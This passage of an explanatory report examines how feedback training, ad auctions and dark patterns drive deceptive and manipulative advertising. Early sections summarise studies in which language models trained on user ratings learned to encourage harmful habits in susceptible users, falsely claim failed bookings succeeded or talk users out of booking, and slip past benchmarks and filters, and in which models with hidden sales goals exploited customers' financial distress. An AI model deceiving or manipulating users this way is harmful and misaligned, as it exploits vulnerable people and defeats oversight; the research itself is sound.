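|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user describes a problem such as drinking or gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals their views | Agree, however extreme the views |

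Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model toward the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the lowest-rated sixteenth, then collected new conversations with the updated model. The model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds.

In those runs, every simulated user was open to rewarding harmful replies, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users susceptible. The model received a short profile of each user, and the profiles of susceptible users included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged these users' harmful habits and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It still targeted susceptible users when the hints of gullibility were removed from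 their profiles, so other cues were enough.

Standard benchmarks for toxicity and for agreeing too readily with users didn't detect the change. The model from the 2% experiment scored about the same on them as it had before training. These benchmarks contain few of the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even at 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, although they improved the model's benchmark scores. The second used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was consistently the best. In the therapy setting, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn to be harmful from borderline conversations that passed. In the booking setting, the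 filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

This is good evidence that a feedback loop can produce targeted manipulation without anyone asking for it. It doesn't show how often that would happen in practice, because the researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harmful replies. Shoppers may also give weaker cues than someone describing their problems to a therapist, although ad platforms usually know more about each person than these short profiles contained.

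### Tests on newer models

Williams and colleagues saw harmful behavior increase in the same way in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Few if any researchers appear to have repeated the 2% experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026, but two newer studies are relevant to it.

In the mock trials by Wei and colleagues, models invented more evidence when facing stubborn jurors than neutral ones, which suggests that a model doesn't always deceive gullible people the most. In both studies, the models used deception where it earned the most reward. However, Wei and colleagues trained a separate model for each juror, so their experiment doesn't test whether one model can identify susceptible listeners.

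*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants in 540 everyday decisions, each with two options. The models received instructions but no further training. The researchers first recorded which option a model recommended, then secretly told it to sell the other one. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight budget as a reason to take it.

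The researchers measured targeting by writing each customer's message in two versions, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now," and comparing how much the sales goal increased the use of each statement as a reason or as pressure to buy. Among the nine open models, the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for those who were not, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. It was slightly smaller for customers who said they didn't understand the subject than for those who said they did, and having nobody to talk to made no difference.

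Of the 15 models, 12 exploited distress or money trouble in this way. Newer models were not consistently better. The effect for money trouble was 21.6 points in the newest Gemini model tested, while GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the operator's option. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it in 31% of replies but used money trouble as an argument less often than its opposite.

The operators' basic instruction was only to get the customer to choose a particular option, so the models exploited customers' troubles without being asked to. If this exploitation swayed customers, training on sales could make it more common. Jiang, Li and colleagues did not measure how customers responded, but they cite an experiment in which AI advisers with a hidden objective increased people's odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold.

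Their results may also help explain why the filters used by Williams and colleagues worked poorly. Even the best language models without special training distinguished exploitative from ordinary sales talk with only about 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Who accepts manipulative offers

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested dark patterns on large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census. In the first experiment, they told participants they had been signed up for a data protection plan that was free at first and then had a monthly fee. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as a button marked "recommended" and a refusal option that appeared only under "Other options". A third group saw these too and had to get through several more screens, with ten-second countdowns, before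 they could refuse.

The acceptance rate was 11% with the plain choice, 26% with mild dark patterns and 42% with aggressive ones. Counting people who quit the experiment as refusals lowers the rate for aggressive dark patterns to 37%. Education made no significant difference with the plain choice, but less educated people were more likely to accept when the page used dark patterns. After adjustment for income and other traits, this difference remained significant only for mild dark patterns.

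The second experiment had 3,777 participants, who each saw up to three dark patterns. Strahilevitz (2022) reported the results by education level in slides with the same title as the paper.

| Education | Accepted without dark patterns | Accepted with dark patterns | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 7.2% | 17.8% | 10.6 |
| Some college or associate's degree | 16.3% | 22.2% | 5.9 |
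| Bachelor's degree or higher | 17.8% | 22.0% | 4.2 |

The least educated group was the most affected by dark patterns but had the lowest acceptance rate. Who would be exploited therefore depends on what an ad system predicts. If education were its only information, a system that selected for the people most likely to buy would show these pages to people who had been to college, while one that selected for the most additional sales would show them to people who had not. Advertisers have good reason to want a system that selects for additional sales, since it avoids paying for sales they would have made anyway.

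Complaints might not reveal the problem. In the first experiment, dark patterns worsened the mood only of people who refused the plan. Some people also accept without knowing it. In the second experiment, a confusing double negative led 33.4% of those who saw it to accept, but only half of them realized they had accepted.

*Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a later British experiment in which 2,252 people reviewed the website of a fictitious investment product and were then offered the chance to buy it. Dark patterns raised acceptance overall, and the most effective was a pale grey "reject" button. The effect did not vary significantly with income or education, whereas earlier research had found a difference by education. Older people seemed slightly more susceptible to two of the three designs, though the estimates by age were uncertain.

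The difference may come from how real the purchase felt. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, 17.3% of participants accepted a plan costing $38.99 a month and 19.8% accepted one costing $8.99, a gap that was not statistically significant. Zac and colleagues argue that participants so indifferent to price may not have believed they would pay. In their own experiment, anyone who accepted went to a payment page and had to choose an amount or cancel. This step weakened two of the three dark patterns, so people are probably more exposed when their payment details are already stored.

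But the British result doesn't show that everyone is equally vulnerable. The participants came from an online research panel, which probably includes few people who struggle with the internet. Income and education are also crude measures of vulnerability. Zac and colleagues cite American research in which decision-making biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated. An ad system can use much more specific information, such as which offers a person has accepted before.

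### Who sees harmful ads

In all three dark-pattern experiments, the researchers assigned pages at random, so the results show how people respond to a page's content but not whom an ad platform would show it to. Ali, Goetzen and colleagues studied that question in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023). They recorded the ads that 132 American users saw on their computers for three months each, between November 2021 and September 2022. People sorted 32,587 of the ads into categories, visiting the advertisers' websites and reading reviews to identify deceptive ones.

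Only 1.8% of the ads were deceptive, but 36 of the 132 participants received 80% of the showings of those ads. Ads for loans and other financial products were also concentrated among fewer participants than ordinary product ads were, as were ads in a category that included gambling and weight-loss programs. Some of the difference is due to chance, because rare ads can't be spread evenly and the sample contained only about four deceptive ads per participant.

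The differences between groups are less likely to be due to chance. Older participants saw a larger share of deceptive ads and clickbait, and Black participants saw more clickbait. The researchers didn't record who had debts, an illness or a gambling addiction, so they can't say whether harmful offers reached the people most susceptible to them.

Both advertisers and Facebook probably contributed to the uneven exposure. Advertisers targeted ads for sensitive products more narrowly than ordinary ads. But for 22% of the problematic ads (those that were deceptive, sensitive, clickbait or possibly against Facebook's rules), the advertiser made every adult in the United States eligible to see them. Demographic differences persisted among these untargeted ads, which suggests that Facebook's delivery system also contributed.

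Even so, the system may not have predicted that older people were easier to mislead. They may click on more ads of every kind, or other advertisers may outbid the deceptive ones for younger people. Meta's internal documents, covered in the next section, describe a more direct mechanism, in which people who click on scam ads then see more of them.

The ads in this study predate current generative tools, so the study provides evidence about targeting but not about what a model writes. In the 2% experiment, by contrast, the same model both identified the susceptible users and wrote the harmful replies.

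### When targeting helps people in need

Uneven exposure to ads is not enough to show exploitation, because targeting can also bring people offers they need. Someone paying 25% interest on a credit card may benefit from an ad for a 12% loan, and a person who can't sleep may be glad to learn about the Nightjar. The Facebook study partly supports this point. Ads for healthcare, jobs, housing and education were also more concentrated than ordinary product ads, but participants didn't dislike them significantly more. Ali and colleagues note that even the financial ads, which participants did dislike more, mixed exploitative products with useful ones.

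A seller could test whether an ad's wording causes most of its sales by randomly showing similar people either the optimized ad or a plain ad for the same offer with its full terms. If 6% of grieving people buy the machine after seeing the optimized Nightjar ad and 5% buy it after seeing the plain one, most of the buyers would probably have wanted it anyway. If only 1% buy it after seeing the plain ad, the optimized wording is responsible for most of the sales. That wording could still be helpful, so the seller would also need to compare how many buyers in each group kept using the machine, asked for a refund or regretted the purchase. Repeating the comparison with people who aren't grieving would show whether the ad harms grieving people more.

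For loans, the important outcomes take longer to appear. A platform could withhold a lender's ads from a random half of the people in debt who would otherwise see them, then compare the two groups' debts, fees and missed payments a year later. If the people who saw the ads were better off, the targeting helped them on average, though some may still have been harmed. A platform can record who clicked and often who applied, but it would need lenders or credit agencies to supply the data on debts, fees and missed payments. It would also need to know who was in debt or grieving, and a dishonest advertiser could use that sensitive information to find the same people.

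## Why ad auctions can favor scams and deceptive advertisers

Training on clicks may lead a model to write more false claims for honest sellers. An ad auction can also raise the share of deceptive ads that people see, even if the ads themselves don't change. The auction gives space to the sellers who can pay the most, and a seller who deceives buyers can often pay more. Economists call this adverse selection, in which the worst sellers gain share because buyers or platforms can't tell them apart from the others.

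### How an auction ranks and prices ads

Google calculates a rank for every ad each time someone searches. According to Google's *About Ad Rank*, the rank depends on the advertiser's bid and on measures of quality such as the expected click rate, the ad's relevance and the landing page. A simplified version is

score = bid per click × predicted click rate × quality adjustment.

The product of the first two terms is the most the platform could expect to earn from showing the ad once. The winner usually pays less than its bid. According to the vendor Seonio's summary of Google's rule, the advertiser pays the minimum price per click needed to clear Google's thresholds and beat the ad below.

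Meta also combines a bid, a predicted response and a quality measure, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. The marketing agency Power Digital gives the formula as the bid times the estimated action rate, plus relevance and quality. The action can be a purchase instead of a click.

Suppose the Nightjar's maker competes for one ad space with the seller of a cheap imitation, and both charge $60. The maker earns $20 per sale, and 2% of people who click buy the machine, so a click is worth $0.40. The imitation costs much less to produce, so its seller earns $45 per sale. The seller falsely calls it "clinically proven", and 3% of people who click buy it, so a click is worth $1.35. The false claim also raises the click rate from 1.0% to 1.3%.

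If both sellers bid what a click is worth to them and the platform makes no quality adjustment, the honest ad scores $4.00 per thousand showings (10 clicks at $0.40) and the deceptive ad scores $17.55 (13 clicks at $1.35), about 4.4 times as much. The deceptive seller only has to match the honest ad's $4.00 score, so it pays about $0.31 per click and keeps $1.04. The honest seller would have to bid over $1.75 per click to win clicks worth $0.40.

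Most of the deceptive seller's advantage comes from profit. Its higher click rate multiplies its score by 1.3, while the higher value of each click multiplies it by almost 3.4. The seller would still win with a click rate of only 0.3%. An auction can therefore favor a deceptive seller even if readers distrust the false claim and click on it less. In that case, training on clicks alone would make the claim rarer.

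These numbers are invented, and an honest seller can have the higher value per click, for example because its customers come back. The example shows only that the bid and click rate do not reveal whether an advertiser's profit comes from deception or from a better product.

### Why a penalty can raise the platform's revenue

The quality adjustment could make the deceptive ad lose if the platform can recognize it. In this example, the imitation loses only if the adjustment cuts its score to less than about 23% of the original. Under Meta's formula, which adds quality instead of multiplying by it, the gap in quality would have to be worth more than $13.55 per thousand showings.

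With a weaker penalty, the deceptive seller still wins but pays a higher price, because it must bid more to reach the same score.

| Score after penalty | Winner | Price per click | Platform's revenue per thousand showings | Deceptive seller's profit per thousand showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Deceptive | $0.31 | $4.00 | $13.55 |
| 50% | Deceptive | $0.62 | $8.00 | $9.55 |
| 25% | Deceptive | $1.23 | $16.00 | $1.55 |
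| 20% | Honest | $0.35 | $3.51 | $0 |

The platform earns the most when the penalty on a deceptive ad is almost large enough to exclude it. The result is less clear across a whole market, because any given penalty will exclude some deceptive sellers and only make others pay more. The deceptive sellers that remain will tend to be those that make the most money per victim.

### Untrustworthy sites among search ads

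Bill Gross, who founded the early search-advertising company Overture, argued by contrast that money was a good filter for search results, presumably because low-quality sites couldn't afford to advertise. Edelman (2006) tested this idea in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, using 1,397 popular search terms at five search engines. For each term, Edelman collected up to 50 ads and the top 50 organic (unpaid) results.

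Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he served on. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked for spyware, scams and other problems.

| Search engine | Untrustworthy organic results | Untrustworthy ads | Untrustworthy ads in top position |
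|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.0% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Yahoo | 1.6% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| MSN | 2.5% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| AOL | 2.8% | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| Ask | 3.1% | 8.2% | 8.0% |

Ads were roughly two to three and a half times as likely as organic results to lead to an untrustworthy site, which counts against Gross's theory. But this doesn't show that bad sites outbid good ones. If they did, the top ad position should have been the most dangerous, but at three of the five search engines it was slightly safer than ads overall. Advertisers' sites may also have had more forms and downloads than organic results, which would have given them more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

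*Quality Uncertainty and Adverse Selection in Sponsored Search Markets*, by Animesh, Ramachandran and Viswanathan, provides more direct evidence on bidding. According to Edelman's summary, lower-quality firms bid more for ads when buyers couldn't judge the product before buying it, while better firms bid more when buyers could inspect it first. A sleep machine is the kind of product buyers can't judge before buying.

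Edelman also studied the seals that websites display to show they are trustworthy. Of the popular sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without its seal. The gap narrowed but remained when he compared only sites with forms or downloads. Of the 287 sites with BBBOnLine's privacy seal, only three (1.0%) were untrustworthy. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, so careful checks may prevent adverse selection, though it had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates.

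TRUSTe disputed the study, saying that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy and was not an authority on privacy. It also said that two of the four bad examples Edelman named had left its program and that it had listed a third by mistake. The published version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), kept both main conclusions. But the data are 20 years old and measure website safety, so they can't show how often search ads make false claims today.

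### What Meta's documents revealed

*Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of articles from The Pulitzer Prizes, begins with a November 2025 Reuters article about internal Meta documents. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

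Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true share was lower but declined to give it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If a ban were the only remedy available, that threshold would make sense only if wrongly banning one honest advertiser did as much harm as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in place. Mistaken bans do hurt honest sellers, but that is a lot of weight to give to one mistaken ban.

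Meta charged suspected scammers below the threshold more to win auctions, a practice it called "penalty bids". Reuters reported that Meta would sell fewer scam ads this way but earn more from each one it did sell, as in the middle rows of the penalty table. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower total ad revenue. If so, Meta lost more revenue from the ads the penalties excluded than it gained from the higher prices.

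According to the same documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system personalizes ads by interest. Suppose someone clicks on the imitation Nightjar's ad and the system raises its predicted click rate for that person from 1.3% to 5%. Under the auction formula, the ad's score rises to $67.50 per thousand showings, and the honest ad wins only if a penalty cuts that score to less than 6% of its value. A penalty that keeps the ad from most people can therefore fail to keep it from those most likely to be deceived.

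In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, according to one document. Stone said this was not a hard limit.

Meta's experience in China suggests that a platform's enforcement has a lot of influence over how many deceptive sellers take part in its ad auction, even if the auction favors them. Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from ads for scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, which Stone said was always meant to be temporary, and the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025.

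### How common deceptive ads are

The available figures differ widely because they count different things. In the study of 132 Facebook users described earlier, 1.8% of the ads were deceptive. Meta's 10% is a share of revenue and includes illegal gambling and banned products. Before Taiwan's government required advertisers to prove their identity, about 18% of Meta's advertising there, by value, broke a rule against false advertising or banned products. Edelman used an analysis by Right Media, an ad marketplace that Yahoo owned, to estimate that deceptive ads made up at least 35% of its inventory.

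Deceptive advertisers could account for a larger share of revenue than of ads if they pay more per showing, as a penalty would make them do. But these sources cover different years, places and kinds of ads, so the gap between their figures isn't evidence that this happened.

None of the figures measures drift, either, because they include ads from sellers who set out to deceive.

### How cheap variants help advertisers evade removal

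When a platform removes ads one at a time, a scammer's profit from each version is roughly

(profit per hour × hours before removal) − cost of making and placing the version.

Suppose a scam earns $10 an hour after paying for its ads, and the platform removes each version after three hours. A version that costs $100 to write and design loses $70. If a model generates it for ten cents, the scammer makes almost $30 and can repeat the process all day.

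Variety also makes detection harder. A filter that looks for exact copies of a banned ad will miss a version with new words and a new picture. If a better filter catches 99% of versions and its errors are independent, a scammer who submits 500 versions has a 99% chance of getting at least one through. The true chance is lower because real versions share features, so a filter that catches one is more likely to catch the rest. If the scammer uses the ads that get through as templates for the next batch, later ads will use more of the wording that the filter misses.

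If a platform bans the whole account, the scammer has to pay for a new one each time, but a new account can be cheap. As a test, a Reuters reporter bought access to ad accounts through resellers for $30 or less each, after telling them he planned to break Meta's rules. At that price, the three-hour scam would no longer make a profit, but one that lasted a day still would. Internal documents also described big spenders who could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting down their accounts.

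Checking advertisers' identities makes replacement accounts harder to get. Meta found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in places that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's government, which also introduced its own detection system and other measures, reports that investment scam ads fell by 96%.

But when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often in other countries, and staff noted that the harm moved there too. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue, and it decided to do so only where the law required. Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of revenue now comes from advertisers Meta considers verified.

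### What ad generators might learn from deceptive ads

The reporter's suspicious test ad asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week on their money. Meta's Advantage+ tool suggested ten variants, with new pictures and text such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income from "our proven system", which did not exist. The tool proposed running all the variants and directing his ad budget to those that performed best.

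The reporter declined because some of the new claims were false. His own ads reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen inquiries. He then told the people who had inquired that the offer was a test. One case can't show how often the tool produces false claims, or whether it learned to do so from click data.

Generators may learn the style of deceptive ads from ads that won past auctions. AdLlama's reward model learned only from ads that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times. An ad that wins more auctions reaches that number sooner, so deceptive advertisers with high bids could supply a disproportionate share of the examples. If ads with phrases like "proven system" won the comparisons used in training, AdLlama could later suggest those phrases to the Nightjar's honest maker.

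This is an inference. Each pair compared two versions of the same ad, so a scammer's pairs would show the model only which of two scam ads got more clicks. Meta may also have removed banned advertisers from the data. A platform could test the inference by training one model on all its records and another on the same records without ads from advertisers it later banned, then giving both models the same honest product pages and counting the unsupported claims in the ads they write.

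### Lawsuits in 2026

Reuters' articles prompted several legal actions. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and the European Commission asked the company how it manages the risks of scam ads. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in April, California's Santa Clara County in May and Rhode Island on October 22.

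Rhode Island alleges that Meta's AI tools sometimes helped scammers make their ads. One ad the state cites promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions, though Stanciuc doesn't say whether AI wrote them. The state wants the court to appoint a monitor and order Meta to deal with the scam ads it creates or delivers.

Private suits make similar claims. In *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026), three plaintiffs allege that Meta actively helped create, place and target fraudulent ads. A suit filed in November, described in *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads* (Richards, 2026), goes further by claiming that Meta directed scam victims to ads from fraudsters who offered to recover their money. If true, this would be an especially harmful result of showing people more of what they clicked on before.

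Meta is contesting these cases. It argues that its terms of service don't promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, as quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). In another case, Facebook users reply that Meta can keep scammers off the platform, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026).

Meta also relies on Section 230, a US law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. The Consumer Federation disputes that the law gives Meta such broad immunity, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). The claim that Meta helped create the ads could matter because the law's protection covers content from someone else.

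Meta may win some of these cases. In August, a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissing a suit over fake investment ads "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

### Auctions that also write the ad

In the auctions described so far, the text exists before the bidding. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines the auction with the writing, for chatbots that mention products in their answers. The model receives a user's question, a list of ads and each advertiser's bid, and writes one answer that includes some of the ads. A higher bid makes the model more likely to favor that advertiser's product.

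The researchers, who work at Alibaba, trained a small model called Qwen3-4B with the reward

sum over ads of (bid × predicted click rate) − penalties for too many ads or bad formatting.

In each round, another language model simulated users and clicked on ads, and these clicks trained a click predictor. The Qwen model then wrote five answers to each question and learned to prefer the one the predictor scored highest. The next round started from the updated model.

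On 3,000 new questions from simulated users, the trained model earned 60% more per question than the best earlier method. The click rate rose from 55% to 76%, even though each answer contained fewer ads.

In an ordinary auction, a high bid buys more showings of a fixed text. With this reward, it also strengthens the training signal for whatever wording gets the advertiser clicks, because a phrase that raises the click rate earns a reward in proportion to the bid. In the earlier calculation, a δ/β of 1 raised the share of false texts from 2% to 5.3%. If an honest seller's bid has that effect on a false phrase, a deceptive seller who bids 3.4 times as much, like the imitation's maker, would raise the phrase's share to about 37%.

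In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, bids change a model's health advice, though the study didn't measure false claims. A user asks for herbal teas suitable for middle-aged and elderly people. The trained model recommends an American ginseng tea for replenishing energy when that tea has the higher bid. When a product called Progesterone Tea has the higher bid, the model recommends it instead, claiming that it "supports endocrine regulation". The untrained model made a similar claim about Progesterone Tea, so the claim didn't originate in training. But the untrained model also described ordinary teas that people could make themselves, while the trained model's published answers recommend only the advertised product.

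To keep the ads faithful, the system couldn't change their titles, but it could write the sentences around them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such ads may contain or encourage misleading claims and make it harder to tell a helpful recommendation from paid persuasion. They also warn that the method could optimize for short-term clicks in a real market, and that simulated users can't fully capture trust or long-term satisfaction. They propose adding accuracy, credibility and clear disclosure to the reward.

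## Whether repeat business makes deceptive advertising unprofitable

In the auction example, the seller of the imitation Nightjar outbid the honest maker because it earned more from each first sale. But a seller that depends on repeat business loses money if a false claim attracts extra buyers this month and drives away people who would have bought for years. Such a seller might stop deceiving customers without any pressure from regulators or platforms.

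Repeat business makes deceptive advertising unprofitable for some products, but only when buyers can tell that the ad misled them and losing them hurts the seller. Whoever chooses the ads also has to take later sales into account, which a system that optimizes for first purchases doesn't do.

### Why honesty can pay

According to LibreTexts' *Advertising as Information*, the economist Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that what an ad conveys depends on when buyers can judge the product. Buyers can inspect a search characteristic, such as a lamp's color, before they pay, so a seller gains little by lying about it. They learn about an experience characteristic, such as the taste of coffee, only by using the product. Nelson thought sellers of good products would advertise more when buyers have to use the product to judge it, because a satisfied customer buys again and is therefore worth more to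 the seller.

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest. The sellers in their model care only about money, and no court enforces their promises. If a seller gives even one customer lower quality than it promised, every customer hears about it and stops trusting that seller. Even then, sellers will cheat if competition has pushed the price down to their costs, because they would have made no profit on the sales they lose. Customers have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money", so that the seller has future profits to lose by cheating.

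In their model, a seller stays honest if

(one period's profit from cheating) / (one period's profit from honesty) < (1 + r) / r,

where a period is the time between purchases and r is the interest rate over that time. If r is 5%, the limit is 21, so cheating pays only if it earns more than 21 times as much as an honest period. The limit depends heavily on how often people buy. With interest at 5% a year, it is about 246 for a product people buy every month, but only 2.6 for a mattress they replace every ten years.

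Klein and Leffler also reinterpret Nelson's point about advertising, arguing that heavy advertising suggests a seller has a reason to keep its promises, because it can recover what it spent on its brand only through years of sales. This reasoning is weaker for online ads that earn back their cost the same day, before buyers have had time to complain.

### The same ad for two sellers

Suppose a coffee seller and a lamp seller each make $10 per sale. After any purchase, a coffee customer has a 60% chance of buying again and a lamp customer has a 10% chance. Ignoring interest, the expected profit from a new customer is

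$10 / (1 − chance of buying again).

Each seller then tries a deceptive ad that brings in 20% more first-time buyers but halves the chance of each repeat purchase. The table shows each ad's total profit divided by the number of customers the honest ad would have attracted, so the figures for the deceptive ad include profit from the extra buyers.

| | Coffee | Lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Profit with the honest ad | $25.00 | $11.11 |
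| Profit with the deceptive ad | $17.14 | $12.63 |
| Change in first purchases | +20% | +20% |
| Change in total profit | −31% | +14% |

With these numbers, deception pays if the normal chance of a repeat purchase is below about 29%. Counting refunds would lower that threshold, while valuing future sales less than present ones would raise it.

A system that tracks only first purchases records the same 20% gain for both sellers. It would choose the deceptive ad for the coffee seller too, cutting that seller's profit by nearly a third. The threat of losing customers protects coffee drinkers only if someone compares the later purchases of people who saw each ad.

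### Claims that buyers can't check

The example assumes that buyers find out the claim is false. Darby and Karni (1973) studied credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. If coffee drinkers never find out, their chance of buying again stays at 60%, and the deceptive ad earns $30 instead of $25. Repeat business then increases the reward for deception. In a review of the economics of deceptive advertising, Rubin reports that deception is most likely and most harmful for credence goods.

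Rao and Wang (2015), in *Demand for “Healthy” Products*, estimated what health claims challenged by the FTC were worth for four products that people buy repeatedly: the cereal Frosted Mini-Wheats, the yogurt Activia, the yogurt drink DanActive and the supplement Airborne. The makers had all agreed to stop making the claims. Using a panel of 40,000 to 60,000 American households, Rao and Wang compared each product's sales before and after the FTC announced the agreement, and adjusted for prices and advertising. They found no significant drop in market share for similar products that were unlikely substitutes, such as Quaker Oats for the cereal.

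Monthly revenue fell by amounts ranging from 12% for Activia to 67% for Airborne. The FTC's announcement both ended the claims and told the public they were unsupported, so these declines combine the two effects. The sample covers only four established brands out of 135 FTC health-claim cases and excludes products sold only online.

Starting in January 2008, Kellogg's advertised Frosted Mini-Wheats as "clinically shown" to improve children's attentiveness by nearly 20%. Rao and Wang estimate that the claim brought in $105 million of extra revenue. That figure is revenue rather than profit, and they attribute the cereal's entire gain in market share over 32 months to the claim. Kellogg's later settled a class action with a $4 million fund. Even if the estimate is much too high, the actual gain could still be many times the settlement.

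Sales of the cereal fell most among households that had not bought it before the claim began. Regular customers reacted least, even though the national press had covered the FTC's findings. This counts against the argument that honesty pays, which assumes that deceptive sellers risk losing their regular customers. Repeat purchases did not expose Dannon's yogurt claims either. Dannon had made them since it launched the two products in 2006 and 2007, and stopped after an FTC order in December 2010.

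### Exaggerations that buyers discover the same day

Repeat business should discourage deception much more at ski resorts. A skier who chooses a resort because it reported eight inches of fresh snow can see from the lift whether the report was accurate. Resorts also rarely go out of business, and many of their customers could come back.

*Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* (Zinman and Zitzewitz, 2016) compared four seasons of daily snow reports from 437 resorts in the United States and Canada with government data. The resorts reported an average of 1.40 inches of new snow a day, compared with 1.22 inches from a government weather model and 1.08 from nearby weather stations. The paper puts the excess at 12–23%, though these averages imply 15–30% relative to the government figures.

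Some of that gap may be real, because developers build resorts in unusually snowy places. But location can't explain why resorts reported about a quarter of an inch more snow on weekends, when more people are free to choose where to ski. The government model showed no significant weekend difference. Most resorts seem to have reported about the same amount on weekends as on weekdays, while perhaps 10–15% added half an inch or more on weekends.

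Weekend exaggeration was smaller at resorts with a money-back guarantee, which typically let skiers reclaim the price of a day's ticket if they stopped after one run. The estimate is fairly uncertain, but it suggests that resorts exaggerated less because disappointed skiers could claim refunds. Without a guarantee, a disappointed skier can't get the money back and may face a long drive to the next resort, so many probably stay.

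In January 2009, a popular ski app made it easier for skiers to post their own reports from the slopes. Exaggeration by resorts then disappeared, and the drop may have been larger at resorts with better iPhone reception. Zinman and Zitzewitz call this result only suggestive, since other new technology, such as slopeside webcams, could also explain it. The result fits Klein and Leffler's model, in which sellers behave well because customers tell each other everything. Reviews may have a similar effect for many online products, if they are genuine and the reviewers can judge whether the advertiser's claim is true.

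The study had no data on ticket sales, so it can't show that exaggeration was profitable. In an earlier version, Zinman and Zitzewitz (2012) reported that website visits suggested skiers were suitably skeptical of weekend reports. If so, the exaggeration misled fewer people, but it may also have hurt honest resorts, because skiers who doubt every weekend report will doubt the accurate ones too.

### Whether misled customers leave

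*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which the ticket resale site StubHub tested a misleading price display on several million people. StubHub had previously shown prices with all fees included. From August 19 to 31, 2015, it didn't show half of its American visitors its fee of about 15% until the checkout page.

People in the hidden-fee group spent about 21% more. They were 14% more likely to buy, and those who bought chose more expensive tickets. Even among visitors with at least ten earlier visits, hiding the fee raised spending by 15%, so experience gave only limited protection.

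On September 1, StubHub hid the fees from everyone. The timing strongly suggests that it adopted this dark pattern because a test showed higher sales. Nobody has documented such a decision as clearly for countdown timers. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub in August 2024 over hidden fees and manipulative designs, including countdown timers, according to the campaign site Deceptive Design.

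Hidden fees did not seem to drive customers away from StubHub. Among people who bought during the experiment, those who had seen hidden fees were 3.3% less likely to leave over the next 12 months. Among people who were already logged in before the experiment began, the difference in return rates was only 0.65% and not statistically significant.

But this comparison can't show whether hidden fees make StubHub lose customers in the long run. The two groups saw different price displays for less than two weeks in August, and then the whole site switched to hidden fees. If hidden fees gradually put people off, both groups would have left at similar rates. A proper test would have kept showing some customers prices with fees included for the whole year.

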